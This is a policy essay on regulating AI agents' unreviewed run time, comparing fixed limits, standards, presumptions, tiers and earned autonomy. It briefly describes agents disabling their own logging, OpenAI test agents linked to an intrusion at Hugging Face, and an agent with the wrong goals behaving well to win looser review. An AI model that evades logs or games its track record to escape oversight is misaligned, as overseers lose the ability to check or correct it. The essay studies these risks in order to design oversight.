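A firm can also profit from delay. If it saves $1,000 a day by skipping reviews and a dispute lasts eight years, it saves about $2.9 million before the court decides. Unless the penalty exceeds that, the firm profits even if it loses. By then the decision may also be of little use to anyone else, since a leading model can have a successor within three months. A firm can delay a case about a fixed limit too, as the French employer did. But a standard gives it more room to do so, because the parties can argue about what the law required, whereas under a rule they argue mainly about what happened.

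Large firms can do all this more easily because they can spread the cost of lawyers and experts over many agents. A small firm that can't afford them may review more often than necessary as a precaution, or give up on long runs altogether. But firms of any size can game a badly drafted rule by splitting a run in two, which costs almost nothing.

Gaming is easier to measure under a rule than under a standard, however. Researchers discovered the French under-reporting because two sets of records had different numbers for the same firms. A standard such as "adequate oversight" has no number to compare, so a regulator could read thousands of well-written risk assessments without learning how many agents had gone too long without review.

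## Enforcing a fixed limit and enforcing a standard

Since firms can game either form of the law, a regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on their good faith. The amount it needs differs greatly between the two forms. In a hypothetical case, a small bookkeeping firm starts an agent at 6 p.m. to tidy its clients' accounts. At 11 p.m. the agent mistakes old invoices for duplicates and begins deleting them, and continues until an employee checks its work at 9 a.m. An eight-hour limit would have required a review at 2 a.m., so the firm clearly broke it. It is much less clear whether the firm also broke a duty of adequate oversight.

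| What the regulator must establish | Eight-hour limit | Duty of adequate oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | The firm that operated the agent | The same |
| What happened | When the agent started and when a person last reviewed its work | The same, plus what the agent could reach and which automated checks it ran under |
| What the law required | A review every eight hours | What careful firms did with similar agents at the time |
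| What the firm knew | Usually matters only for the size of the penalty | Which risks it knew about or should have known about |
| Whether a review would have helped | Only if a client sues for damages | In damages claims, and often in deciding what was adequate |

### Trustworthy logs

Both of the times that an inspector needs for the eight-hour limit usually come from the firm's own log, and a firm facing a penalty could change them. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code for each log entry also depends on the code before it:

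code for entry n = hash(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

If the bookkeeping firm later adds a false 2 a.m. review to the log, every code after it changes. The firm could recompute them all, so it should also have to send its latest code to an outsider every hour. The outsider's copies would not match a rewritten log, so the firm could falsify at most the last hour without anyone noticing.

This protects entries from later changes, but an entry may have been false from the start, and the log may omit whole runs. An agent with administrator rights could also switch off the logging, so the log has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. The model supplier's bill can reveal all of these problems, for instance if it shows heavy use until 9 a.m. but the log shows the agent pausing at 2 a.m.

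An inspector with complete records doesn't need to check every run. If 2% of a firm's runs broke the limit, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of 87%:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the firm has left those runs off its list, the probability is zero however many runs the inspector checks.

Existing advice on logs covers most of what an inspector would need. In August, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) published guidance on agents, *人工智能(AI)：個人資料保障模範框架 — 代理式人工智能篇* (2026), which suggests recording an agent's actions, their times, the tools it used, the data it accessed and the reasons for its decisions. The list doesn't mention human reviews. The EU's AI Act comes closer. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it requires logs of when each use started and ended, and who verified the results.

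Privacy law often calls for deleting logs that regulators want firms to keep. The PCPD tells organisations to set a maximum period for keeping records that contain personal data. The AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. If a client of the bookkeeping firm noticed the missing invoices in the seventh month, the firm might already have deleted the evidence, even if it had followed both the PCPD's guidance and the Act.

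### Who reviewed the work and who ran the agent

A log entry that reads "approved by A. Khan, 02:00" proves only that Khan's account was used, possibly by another agent with Khan's password. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised. A fingerprint check at the checkpoint would be better evidence that a person was there. The system could also record which files the reviewer opened. The law's definition of a review would have to specify which of these records a firm must keep, or each inspector would decide differently.

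Several companies may share control of one agent. The bookkeeping firm might rent its agent from a software company, which built it on another company's model and runs it on a separate hosting company's computers. The software company can build in a timer and the hosting company can cut off the run, but only the bookkeeping firm can tell whether an invoice is a duplicate. Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that European law can place separate obligations on the supplier of the model, the supplier of the agent and the business that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing gaps in what these companies know about one another.

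A duration limit could avoid some of these disputes by making the business that chose the task responsible for review and requiring its suppliers to provide a working timer and log. Under a standard, a court would more often have to divide the blame, and each company could argue that another was better placed to notice the deletions.

When an unknown agent causes harm, the victim or regulator has to identify its operator before they know whose logs to request. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents.

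### Runs inside AI companies

Those agents were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so a duration limit that covered only products on sale would not have applied to them. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, partly covers internal use. It requires the largest developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But these summaries don't show how long a company's agents ran or who reviewed the agents' work.

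To enforce either form inside these companies, a regulator would need legal power to inspect their runs. For a fixed limit, companies could send the regulator the hourly codes from their internal logs. The codes would reveal nothing about secret research, but an inspector who later saw the log could use them to check that nobody had rewritten it. The regulator could also station staff at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

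Under a standard, inspectors would have to understand what the agents were doing as well as how long they ran. Even the outside experts who investigated the Hugging Face incident needed a model's help to get through the transcripts. A regulator would need people with similar skills, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee agents.

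### Proving that oversight was inadequate

If a client sues the bookkeeping firm for breaching a duty of adequate oversight, the client first has to show what good practice was. Published guides such as OpenAI's are useful evidence, although OpenAI sells agents. They are also evidence only for a particular period. A guide from August 2026 can't show what a firm should have known in March, and many users of coding agents switched from manual approval to automatic checks in between. A court hearing the case in 2029 might have to reconstruct what was normal in a single month.

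The client also has to show that the firm knew, or should have known, about the risk. The obvious evidence is alerts, complaints and internal messages, and in OpenAI's case there was a security alert two weeks before the break-in. This requirement gives firms a reason not to test their reviewers, because a firm that plants errors and finds that its reviewers miss most of them has created evidence against itself, while a firm that never tests can say it didn't know. A court could answer that a careful firm would have tested, but the client would have to prove that too.

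Finally, in a damages claim, the client must show that better oversight would have prevented the loss. The agent deleted invoices for ten hours from 11 p.m., so a review at 2 a.m. could not have saved those deleted in the first three hours. For the other seven, the court has to estimate whether the reviewer would have noticed the deletions. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. If the reviewer's chance were the same, the client would lose, because civil courts usually require proof that oversight would more likely than not have prevented the loss.

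The result changes if the firm skipped several reviews, each with an independent chance of finding the problem. Two reviews would have found it with a probability of 63%:

1 − 0.61² ≈ 0.63

If each review caught only 13.6% of problems, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the client would need to show that the firm had skipped five reviews. The worse a firm's reviews are, the easier it is for the firm to argue that skipping them made no difference. Courts could avoid this by awarding a share of the loss, such as 39%, which some legal systems allow in some kinds of case.

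Private lawsuits are still difficult under a fixed limit. In the United States, breaking a safety statute can settle that a defendant was careless, but the claimant has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. A fixed limit is mainly useful in public enforcement, where a regulator can fine the firm for missing the 2 a.m. review whether or not the review would have helped. If the law allows it, a regulator can also enforce a standard without proving harm, but it has to prove that the oversight was inadequate.

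### Montana's speed law

In December 1995, after Congress repealed the national speed limit, Montana went back to no numerical daytime limit for cars on most of its rural highways. Its law required drivers to travel in a "careful and prudent manner" and no faster than was "reasonable and proper" under the conditions. They had to take into account factors including traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, road surface and width, and how far ahead they could see.

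In March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles and ticketed him for driving 85 miles an hour. The road was narrow, hilly and winding, but Stanko's car was nearly new and he had not hit anyone or lost control. The officer gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. When the case reached the Montana Supreme Court, the state's lawyer couldn't give the judges a number either.

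In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. It held that the law was too vague to satisfy the state constitution's guarantee of due process, because ordinary drivers couldn't tell what speed would break it. It also objected that the law left police officers, prosecutors and judges to set the limit case by case. In 1999, the legislature adopted numerical speed limits, including 75 miles an hour on rural interstates.

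The law failed despite its list of conditions, because drivers could learn from the list what to consider but not how fast they could go. A duty to review agents in proportion to their autonomy, permissions and past errors would have the same defect. Drivers at least share a sense of which speeds are dangerous, while nobody has a comparable sense of how long an agent can safely work alone.

Even so, a duty of adequate oversight would probably survive a vagueness challenge in an American court if lawmakers wrote it carefully. Stanko was an individual facing a criminal charge, and the US Supreme Court allows more vagueness in the regulation of business. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court reasoned that companies can study the law before they act and may be able to ask officials what it means, and that civil penalties are less serious than criminal ones. A law is also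 less likely to be too vague if it punishes only people who knew they were doing wrong. An agency that answered firms' questions and began with warnings would therefore be less likely to lose a challenge than one that fined engineers after the first accident.

### What current law and guidance require

No country seems to have a law that caps the hours or steps an AI agent may run without human review. Five current documents address agent oversight in other ways. One, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is joint guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the American agencies CISA and the NSA, and partners in other countries.

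| Document | Does it bind firms? | Approach | Numbers on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, but not yet | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context | Two people must confirm some biometric matches |
| China's Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | Not directly | Three classes of decision | None |
| China's security guidelines, July 2026 | No | Precautions from installation to removal | None |
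| Singapore's framework for agentic AI, January 2026 | No | Human approval at significant points | None |
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | No | Security practices for designing and using agents | None |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice signs of trouble, disregard its output and stop it. They must also stay aware that they may trust the system too much. Another article requires the business using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

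Neither article specifies how often anyone must check on the agent. If an agent has a stop button but the person trained to press it is asleep, a regulator could argue that nobody is overseeing the agent effectively, in the Act's words, "during the period in which they are in use". The firm could reply that Article 14 is about designing a system that people can oversee, and that its design allows this. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people.

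The Act has no separate category for agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition that didn't depend on how a system is built. An agent's obligations depend mostly on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so Article 14 applies to it even if it finishes in a minute. An agent that writes code all night usually isn't high-risk, although it can do far more damage. The bookkeeping firm's agent probably wouldn't be either, unless it also judged people's creditworthiness.

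These obligations were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted this summer, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the obligations apply, a firm that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

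European standards bodies are drafting technical standards that will explain how to comply with the Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that early in 2026 most of these drafts were still confidential, and that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. They think a supplier should first list all of its agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behaviour changes in ways its supplier can't trace. That would be stricter than any duration limit, because such an agent couldn't lawfully run for any length of time.

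The standards could make Article 14 more precise, and suppliers will have a large say in how. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing the standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also expect agents to complicate the division of work between national regulators and the AI Office, which could delay enforcement when it is most urgent.

### China's Opinions and security guidelines

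On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator and two economic ministries issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The sixth item calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. Users must keep the right to know about the decisions an agent makes by itself and the final say over them. The Opinions don't assign particular actions to these classes, so they leave open whether an agent may make a payment or delete a file without asking.

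Accounts differ on how much force the Opinions have. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the Chinese government published in English, calls them implementation guidelines. Geopolitechs writes that companies in sensitive sectors will face filing requirements, testing and product recalls. The official text mentions these measures, but it directs regulators to introduce them in accordance with existing laws. It contains no penalties and no compliance deadline for companies, and many of its items only call for officials to study, explore or encourage something.

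The Opinions are therefore best understood as instructions to officials. To punish a company, a regulator would have to rely on another law, such as one on data protection. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a translation of an official interview, the internet regulator presents the Opinions as a way to carry out the government's "AI+" policy. That policy aims for over 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027, so officials have a strong reason not to slow agents down. Binding requirements may still follow, because the Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

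China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, followed with security guidelines for agents on 1 July. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao describes the country's July measures as part of a shift toward more detailed and operational rules. But *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, a notice from the American trade body USITO in Beijing, describes the agent guidelines as meant to help people and organisations use agents securely. The guidelines help them follow existing laws and add no penalties of their own.

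The PCPD drew on these guidelines for a checklist in its own guidance. The checklist says users should switch on logging, give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, define high-risk operations in advance, and regularly check its long-term memory by hand. "Regularly" could mean every day or every month. The PCPD is more definite that a person should keep final control when an agent is about to do something irreversible or unusual that could seriously affect someone, such as permanently deleting personal data. Its guidance is only for reference, but Hong Kong's privacy law binds organisations that use agents, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't itself be responsible for the data.

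### Singapore and the security agencies

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as before an agent does something hard to undo, and to check that people's approvals remain effective over time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* treats agents as a security problem. It groups their risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability, and has no separate heading for how long an agent runs.

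Neither document carries a penalty, but both could matter in court. If the bookkeeping firm had ignored advice that security agencies in several countries had published months before, its client could use that to show the firm should have known better. A firm that had followed the advice would have a better defence. The documents would be less help to a court deciding how often the firm should have reviewed the agent's work, because neither specifies an interval.

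### An inventory of agents

Whether it is enforcing a fixed limit or a standard, a regulator often doesn't know which agents exist. An American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would address this problem. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, summarises the bill, which Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in September. The bill would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write standards for finding and controlling agents. An organisation following them would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

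Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports on a bill that would give NIST a year to write standards for AI agents, including standards for tamper-proof logs of what agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when they bid for new work. The bill doesn't limit how long an agent may run or require anyone to review its work.

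An inventory would nevertheless make a duration limit much easier to enforce if each entry also recorded when the agent started and when a person last reviewed it. Software could then list every agent that had run for more than eight hours without review, and inspectors could draw random samples from a complete list of agents. Under a standard, the inventory would help prove what a firm knew. The bookkeeping firm could hardly claim not to know that its agent could delete invoices if its own inventory listed that permission.

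Keeping such a list would be difficult. Gottheimer's office points out that employees can start agents themselves and that agents can arrive inside other companies' software. A lead agent can create hundreds of sub-agents that last only a few minutes, so the law would have to specify whether each needs its own entry. The agents that most worry lawmakers are the least likely to be listed, unless the organisation searches its network for them. Several of the bill's supporters, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell network security and would probably gain customers from such a requirement.

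The bill has probably not advanced since September. On 21 September, IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) still described it as introduced. Axios gave the date of introduction as 3 September, but Gottheimer's office gave it as 9 September. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the technology coalition Chamber of Progress hopes consumer protection will get more attention once Democrats take the majority in January.

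Other American proposals deal with shutting agents down or with checking the companies that sell them. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. Axios describes a Senate bill that would have independent bodies examine the security of companies selling agents. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills that month, and that leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

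### Who pays for enforcement

Small firms pay more per run for logging than large firms do. If a reliable logging system costs $20,000 a year, a firm with 200 runs pays $100 for each, while a firm with 200,000 runs pays ten cents. Under a fixed limit, the company that sells the agent can take over most of this cost by building an eight-hour timer, a review screen and a log into its product once for all its customers. It can't do the same under a standard of "adequate oversight", because what is adequate depends on what each customer lets the agent do.

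A small firm would still have to provide the reviewer. The bookkeeping firm has nobody at work at 2 a.m., so under an eight-hour limit its agent would wait until morning. The delay would be a modest loss for a firm that only needs its accounts tidy by the end of the week, but a serious one for a small company that competes with larger ones to fix customers' websites overnight. Under a standard, either firm could let a harmless agent continue, at the risk that a court would later disagree.

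The regulator's workload differs even more. Software can compare the times in a million log entries in minutes, so under a fixed limit the regulator would spend most of its effort finding false or missing entries. Under a standard, an official has to study the agent, the task and the firm's decisions in every case. If that took one official four weeks, a team of ten could finish about 120 cases a year. The team would presumably choose the worst accidents and seldom investigate firms whose agents had so far avoided accidents by luck.

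People harmed by agents bear some of the cost of a standard. The bookkeeping firm's client knows that its invoices are missing, but the firm holds the log and the employees' messages. American courts can order a defendant to hand over such evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, lets courts do the same in claims over defective products, including software, if the claimant has a plausible case. The client must still pay someone to interpret the evidence.

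Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove some of the evidence used to enforce both fixed limits and standards. If the bookkeeping firm ran one on its own computers, no model supplier would have a second record of the agent's activity, and the firm could delete the timer from the software. The firm would still have clients, employees and an address, so a regulator could inspect it much like any other business. But the firm would have to build and test its own logs and bear the full cost, which customers of a large supplier share.

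Private individuals are harder to regulate under either a fixed limit or a standard. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, while the Chinese guidelines offer them advice. Somebody who runs a downloaded model at home could let it work for a month without anyone else knowing. If it damaged a company's systems, investigators might trace it through the accounts and internet connection it used. But an eight-hour limit would not have stopped the run, and a damages award might be worth little if the person running the model couldn't pay.

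## Presumptions, tiers and limits triggered by actions

Suppose a property-management company uses an agent to pay repair contractors from accounts it holds for landlords. One weekend, while the office is empty, the agent works through 600 invoices in a thirty-hour run from 6 a.m. on Saturday to noon on Sunday. At 1 a.m. on Sunday it reads a forged email saying that a roofing contractor has changed banks, and it updates the contractor's account number. It then pays the forger $40,000 at 1.30 a.m., $30,000 at 4 a.m. and $20,000 at 7 a.m. By the time an accountant notices on Monday, the money is gone.

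An eight-hour limit would have required reviews at 2 p.m., 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Even a careful reviewer could have stopped only the last payment. Under a duty of adequate oversight, the landlords would have to persuade a court, perhaps years later, that a careful company would have had someone look on Saturday night. Lawmakers can also choose options between these two, and each would apply differently to the weekend.

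### Presuming that oversight was inadequate

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion the law draws from a fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. A law could presume that oversight was inadequate whenever an agent worked for more than eight hours without review. The landlords would then need only the times in the log to trigger the presumption. The company would have to show that thirty unreviewed hours were safe, for instance because its bank held every payment to a new account until Monday. The company had no such arrangement, so it would probably lose.

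The presumption mainly addresses the difficulty of proving a breach of a standard, because it puts the burden of proof on the party that has the logs, the messages and the engineers. It also reduces over-inclusion, since a company owes nothing if it proves that its agent was isolated.

In exchange, some companies have to prepare a defence. In the earlier invented example, a case cost $200 under a standard and $20 under a rule. If one case in ten runs past eight hours and also needs a $150 file of evidence, the average cost under a presumption is $35. If half of all cases do, the average is $95. A presumption therefore costs least when most ordinary runs stay within the limit.

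The law also has to specify how much proof the company needs to rebut the presumption. In American federal courts, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the opposing party only to produce some evidence, and the claimant still has to persuade the court. A company could meet that burden with one favourable expert report. A presumption that required the company to prove its oversight was adequate would be much harder to rebut.

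### How American courts chose a form for detention

The US Supreme Court has faced a similar choice over how long the police may hold someone before a judge reviews the arrest. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), it considered a Florida system in which a person arrested without a warrant could spend a month or more in jail on a prosecutor's decision alone. The Court required a judge to decide "promptly after arrest" whether there was good reason to hold the person. It set no fixed time limit because it wanted to let states design their own procedures.

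Courts then disagreed about what "promptly" meant. Riverside County in California allowed two days but didn't count weekends or holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a review within 48 hours is generally prompt enough. It said the vague standard had given too little guidance and had drawn federal judges into supervising local jails.

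The 48-hour limit works as a presumption in both directions. Within that time, the prisoner can still win by proving that the delay was unreasonable, for example because the police were looking for evidence to justify the arrest. After that, the government has to prove an emergency or another extraordinary circumstance. The Court ruled out weekends as an excuse. If courts treated agents the same way, the property manager couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody was in the office.

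The choice of 48 hours was less certain than the choice of form. The appeals court had set 36 hours, and Justice Scalia, dissenting, would have set 24. The limit also had a side effect in Memphis, where police used "48-hour holds" to detain suspects while they gathered more evidence. An appeals court in Tennessee later criticised the practice. The Supreme Court had said that delay for this purpose was unreasonable, but the holds were hard to challenge because they fell within the 48 hours.

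The Court refused to set a fixed time limit for roadside stops. In *United States v. Sharpe* (1985), officers held the driver of a pickup truck for about 20 minutes before a drug agent arrived and smelled marijuana. The appeals court thought this was too long. The Supreme Court disagreed and asked whether the police had worked diligently to confirm or dispel their suspicions quickly. It thought the driver had caused much of the delay by driving on when the police signalled him to stop. A fixed 20-minute limit, which the American Law Institute had once proposed, would have rewarded him for that delay.

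Arrests without a warrant are very common and nearly all need the same short review, so a fixed time limit suits them. Roadside stops need different amounts of time for different reasons. Asking whether anyone has reviewed an agent's work is more like the question after an arrest, while asking whether an engineer was right to let an agent finish a delicate repair before stopping it is more like the question in *Sharpe*. The comparison is limited, however, because every hour in jail harms the prisoner, while most unreviewed hours of an agent's work harm nobody.

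### The EU's presumption about training computation

The EU's AI Act already uses a numerical presumption, though it is based on training rather than running time. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then has extra duties, such as testing the model for large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents, unless it shows that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later.

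The number's great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Osogami gives a rule of thumb:

Training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Those figures put its training compute at nearly four times the EU's threshold.

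Critics object that thresholds like this are arbitrary and have no scientific basis. The researcher Sara Hooker, whom Osogami cites, argues that the thresholds should change as data, training methods and model designs improve, and that regulators should also test for specific risks. If a new method produced a model as capable as Llama 3.1 with a tenth of the computation, the model would fall below the threshold, and the Commission could designate it only after noticing it.

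A crude numerical threshold is easier to defend as a presumption than as a final decision, because a provider can contest it when it wrongly covers a model and the Commission can step in when it wrongly leaves one out. A presumption about agents could work the same way, so that a regulator could require earlier review of an agent that moves money, even if it never ran for eight hours.

### A safe harbour for regular review

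A safe harbour is conduct that the law treats as compliant without further inquiry. If review every eight hours were a safe harbour, a company that reviewed its agents that often would know it had met its duty. A company that waited longer would not automatically be in breach, but a court could examine its oversight under the ordinary standard.

The safe harbour removes the uncertainty that leads some firms to take too much care and others too little. It also helps small companies that can't afford legal advice. Its main weakness is that it protects companies even when eight hours is clearly too long, as it was for the live agent in the earlier calculation.

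The property manager could have paid someone to log in at 2 p.m., 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and press "approve". If the safe harbour required nothing more, the landlords would have no claim even for the payment at 7 a.m., an hour after a review that should have prevented it. The law could limit the protection to companies whose reviewers had seen every change to a bank account, or regularly found errors planted to test them. Either condition would direct the protection to companies that better deserve it, but would make it harder to tell whether a company qualifies.

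A law could also combine a safe harbour with a presumption:

| Time since the last review | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 hours | The company has complied if the review met the conditions. |
| 8 to 24 hours | The claimant has to prove that oversight was inadequate. |
| More than 24 hours | The company has to prove that oversight was adequate. |

The thirty-hour run falls in the last row. This arrangement gives firms two thresholds to stay under instead of one, but crossing either has a smaller effect. If a company expected to lose no cases in the first row, 30% in the second and 80% in the third, one extra minute would raise its chance of losing by at most 50 percentage points. Under a fixed limit, one extra minute could raise it from zero to nearly 100%.

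### Tiers by possible harm

Tiers set different limits for agents according to the harm they could do. A simple set might look like this:

| What the agent can do | Limit between reviews |
|---|---|
| Read records but change nothing | One week |
| Change records that staff can restore | 48 hours |
| Move money or send data outside the company | 4 hours |

Tiers make a rule less likely to cover too much or too little, and three tiers provide most of the benefit. China also sorts agents' decisions into three classes, but according to who may make them and without time limits. The drawback of tiers is that somebody has to classify every agent, and an agent's tier can change during a run if it gains a new permission.

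Because the property manager's agent can make payments, it would need a review every four hours, even while it is only reading invoices. The review at 2 a.m. would come half an hour after the forger received the first $40,000. If the reviewer noticed the changed account, the other $50,000 would be safe. The company would need seven reviews over the weekend, four of them between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m.

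It could avoid this by dividing the job. One agent, without access to the bank, would check invoices over the weekend and prepare a list of payments. On Monday an accountant would read the list, and a second agent would make the payments in a few minutes. Lawmakers should want this, because the agent that works unsupervised can no longer move money. But if the second agent started automatically on Sunday, the payments would go out without review. The law would therefore have to treat the two agents as one system whenever the output of one led to payments by the other.

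### Limits on how long weapons may operate

Negotiators on autonomous weapons have had the same trouble deciding what counts as one system. On 4 September 2026, a UN-backed Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report that describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have counted as part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might under the new one. In a network of sensors and weapons, the combination can also change from one attack to the next, so nobody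 may be able to identify it beforehand.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. A commander who approves an attack judges who is near the target at that moment. The longer the weapon searches and the further it travels, the less reliable that judgement becomes as a guide to whom it may hit. Instructions to an agent can go out of date in the same way. The property manager gave instructions on Friday and could not have accounted for an email that arrived on Sunday.

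States have considered limits on how long autonomous weapons may operate since at least 2023, when a UN group of governmental experts recommended limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, but it gives no figure for any of them. Under the draft, a weapon should also not be able to change the main parameters of its mission without a person's involvement. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows three later drafts before the final report.

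Before the final session, ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the elements in the draft report. It also called for a future treaty to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. These would be bright-line rules about targets, which states could adopt without deciding how long a weapon may operate.

The review conference of the weapons convention in November 2026 did not settle the limits or their legal force. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a text from about 2 a.m. on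 the last night still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but both were gone by 3.30 a.m. because of Russian objections. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the two accounts agree on the outcome.

It is easier to agree on a list of things to limit than on specific numbers. Such a list gives commanders factors to consider without setting a point at which they must stop, much as Montana's speed law gave drivers no numerical limit. Armies have some reason to accept this, since ten minutes of operation over a crowded town may be worse than ten hours over open sea.

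### Autonomy that an agent earns

A limit can also start short and lengthen as an agent builds up a good record. Osogami's procedure lengthens it one step at a time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, supports the general idea. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default" and advise developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's measured performance. The Consensus is not a policy document, and it doesn't specify how good a record must be or how much autonomy a given record should earn.

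The formula for the best interval gives a rough answer. If an agent has worked for H hours without an incident, a regulator can be about 95% confident that its hazard rate is below 3/H per hour. Using this as the hazard rate gives:

T = √(2cH ÷ 3h)

With the earlier figures of $50 for a review and $1,000 of damage an hour, T is the square root of H/30, so the interval doubles only when the record becomes four times as long. An agent with 120 clean hours would get a two-hour interval, and one with 1,920 would get eight hours.

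If the property manager's agent had already worked 60 weekends of 30 hours each without trouble, it would qualify for an interval of 7.7 hours based on its 1,800 clean hours. To qualify for 30 hours, it would need 27,000 clean hours, or about 17 years of weekends. A vendor could collect 27,000 clean hours in one weekend from 900 customers. But forgers could then send the same kind of email to all 900, and a shared record from before the forgery became common would be a poor predictor of later performance.

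A limit of this kind corrects a problem with fixed limits, which rule out more safe runs as agents improve. It also makes new agents prove themselves. But it gives companies a reason not to find incidents, because each one they report would shorten their interval. Even an honest record omits any incidents that reviewers miss. If they catch only 39% of incidents, the hazard could be 2.6 times as high as it appears, and the 60 weekends would justify an interval of less than five hours.

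If the record restarts with each new model, a company that updates its model every few months may never accumulate enough hours. Bengio and colleagues say their controls cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and don't address agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. Such an agent would have an excellent record if it behaved well to earn a longer interval.

### Review before irreversible actions

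Every form discussed so far would let the first $40,000 leave before anyone looked. A law could instead require a person's approval before certain actions, however long the agent had been running. Bengio and colleagues list four triggers from Singapore's framework for agents: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and boundaries set by the user.

Some products already have limits triggered by actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before taking actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Agents on Amazon's Bedrock service can ask a person to confirm an action, or hand control back so that the person can correct the details first.

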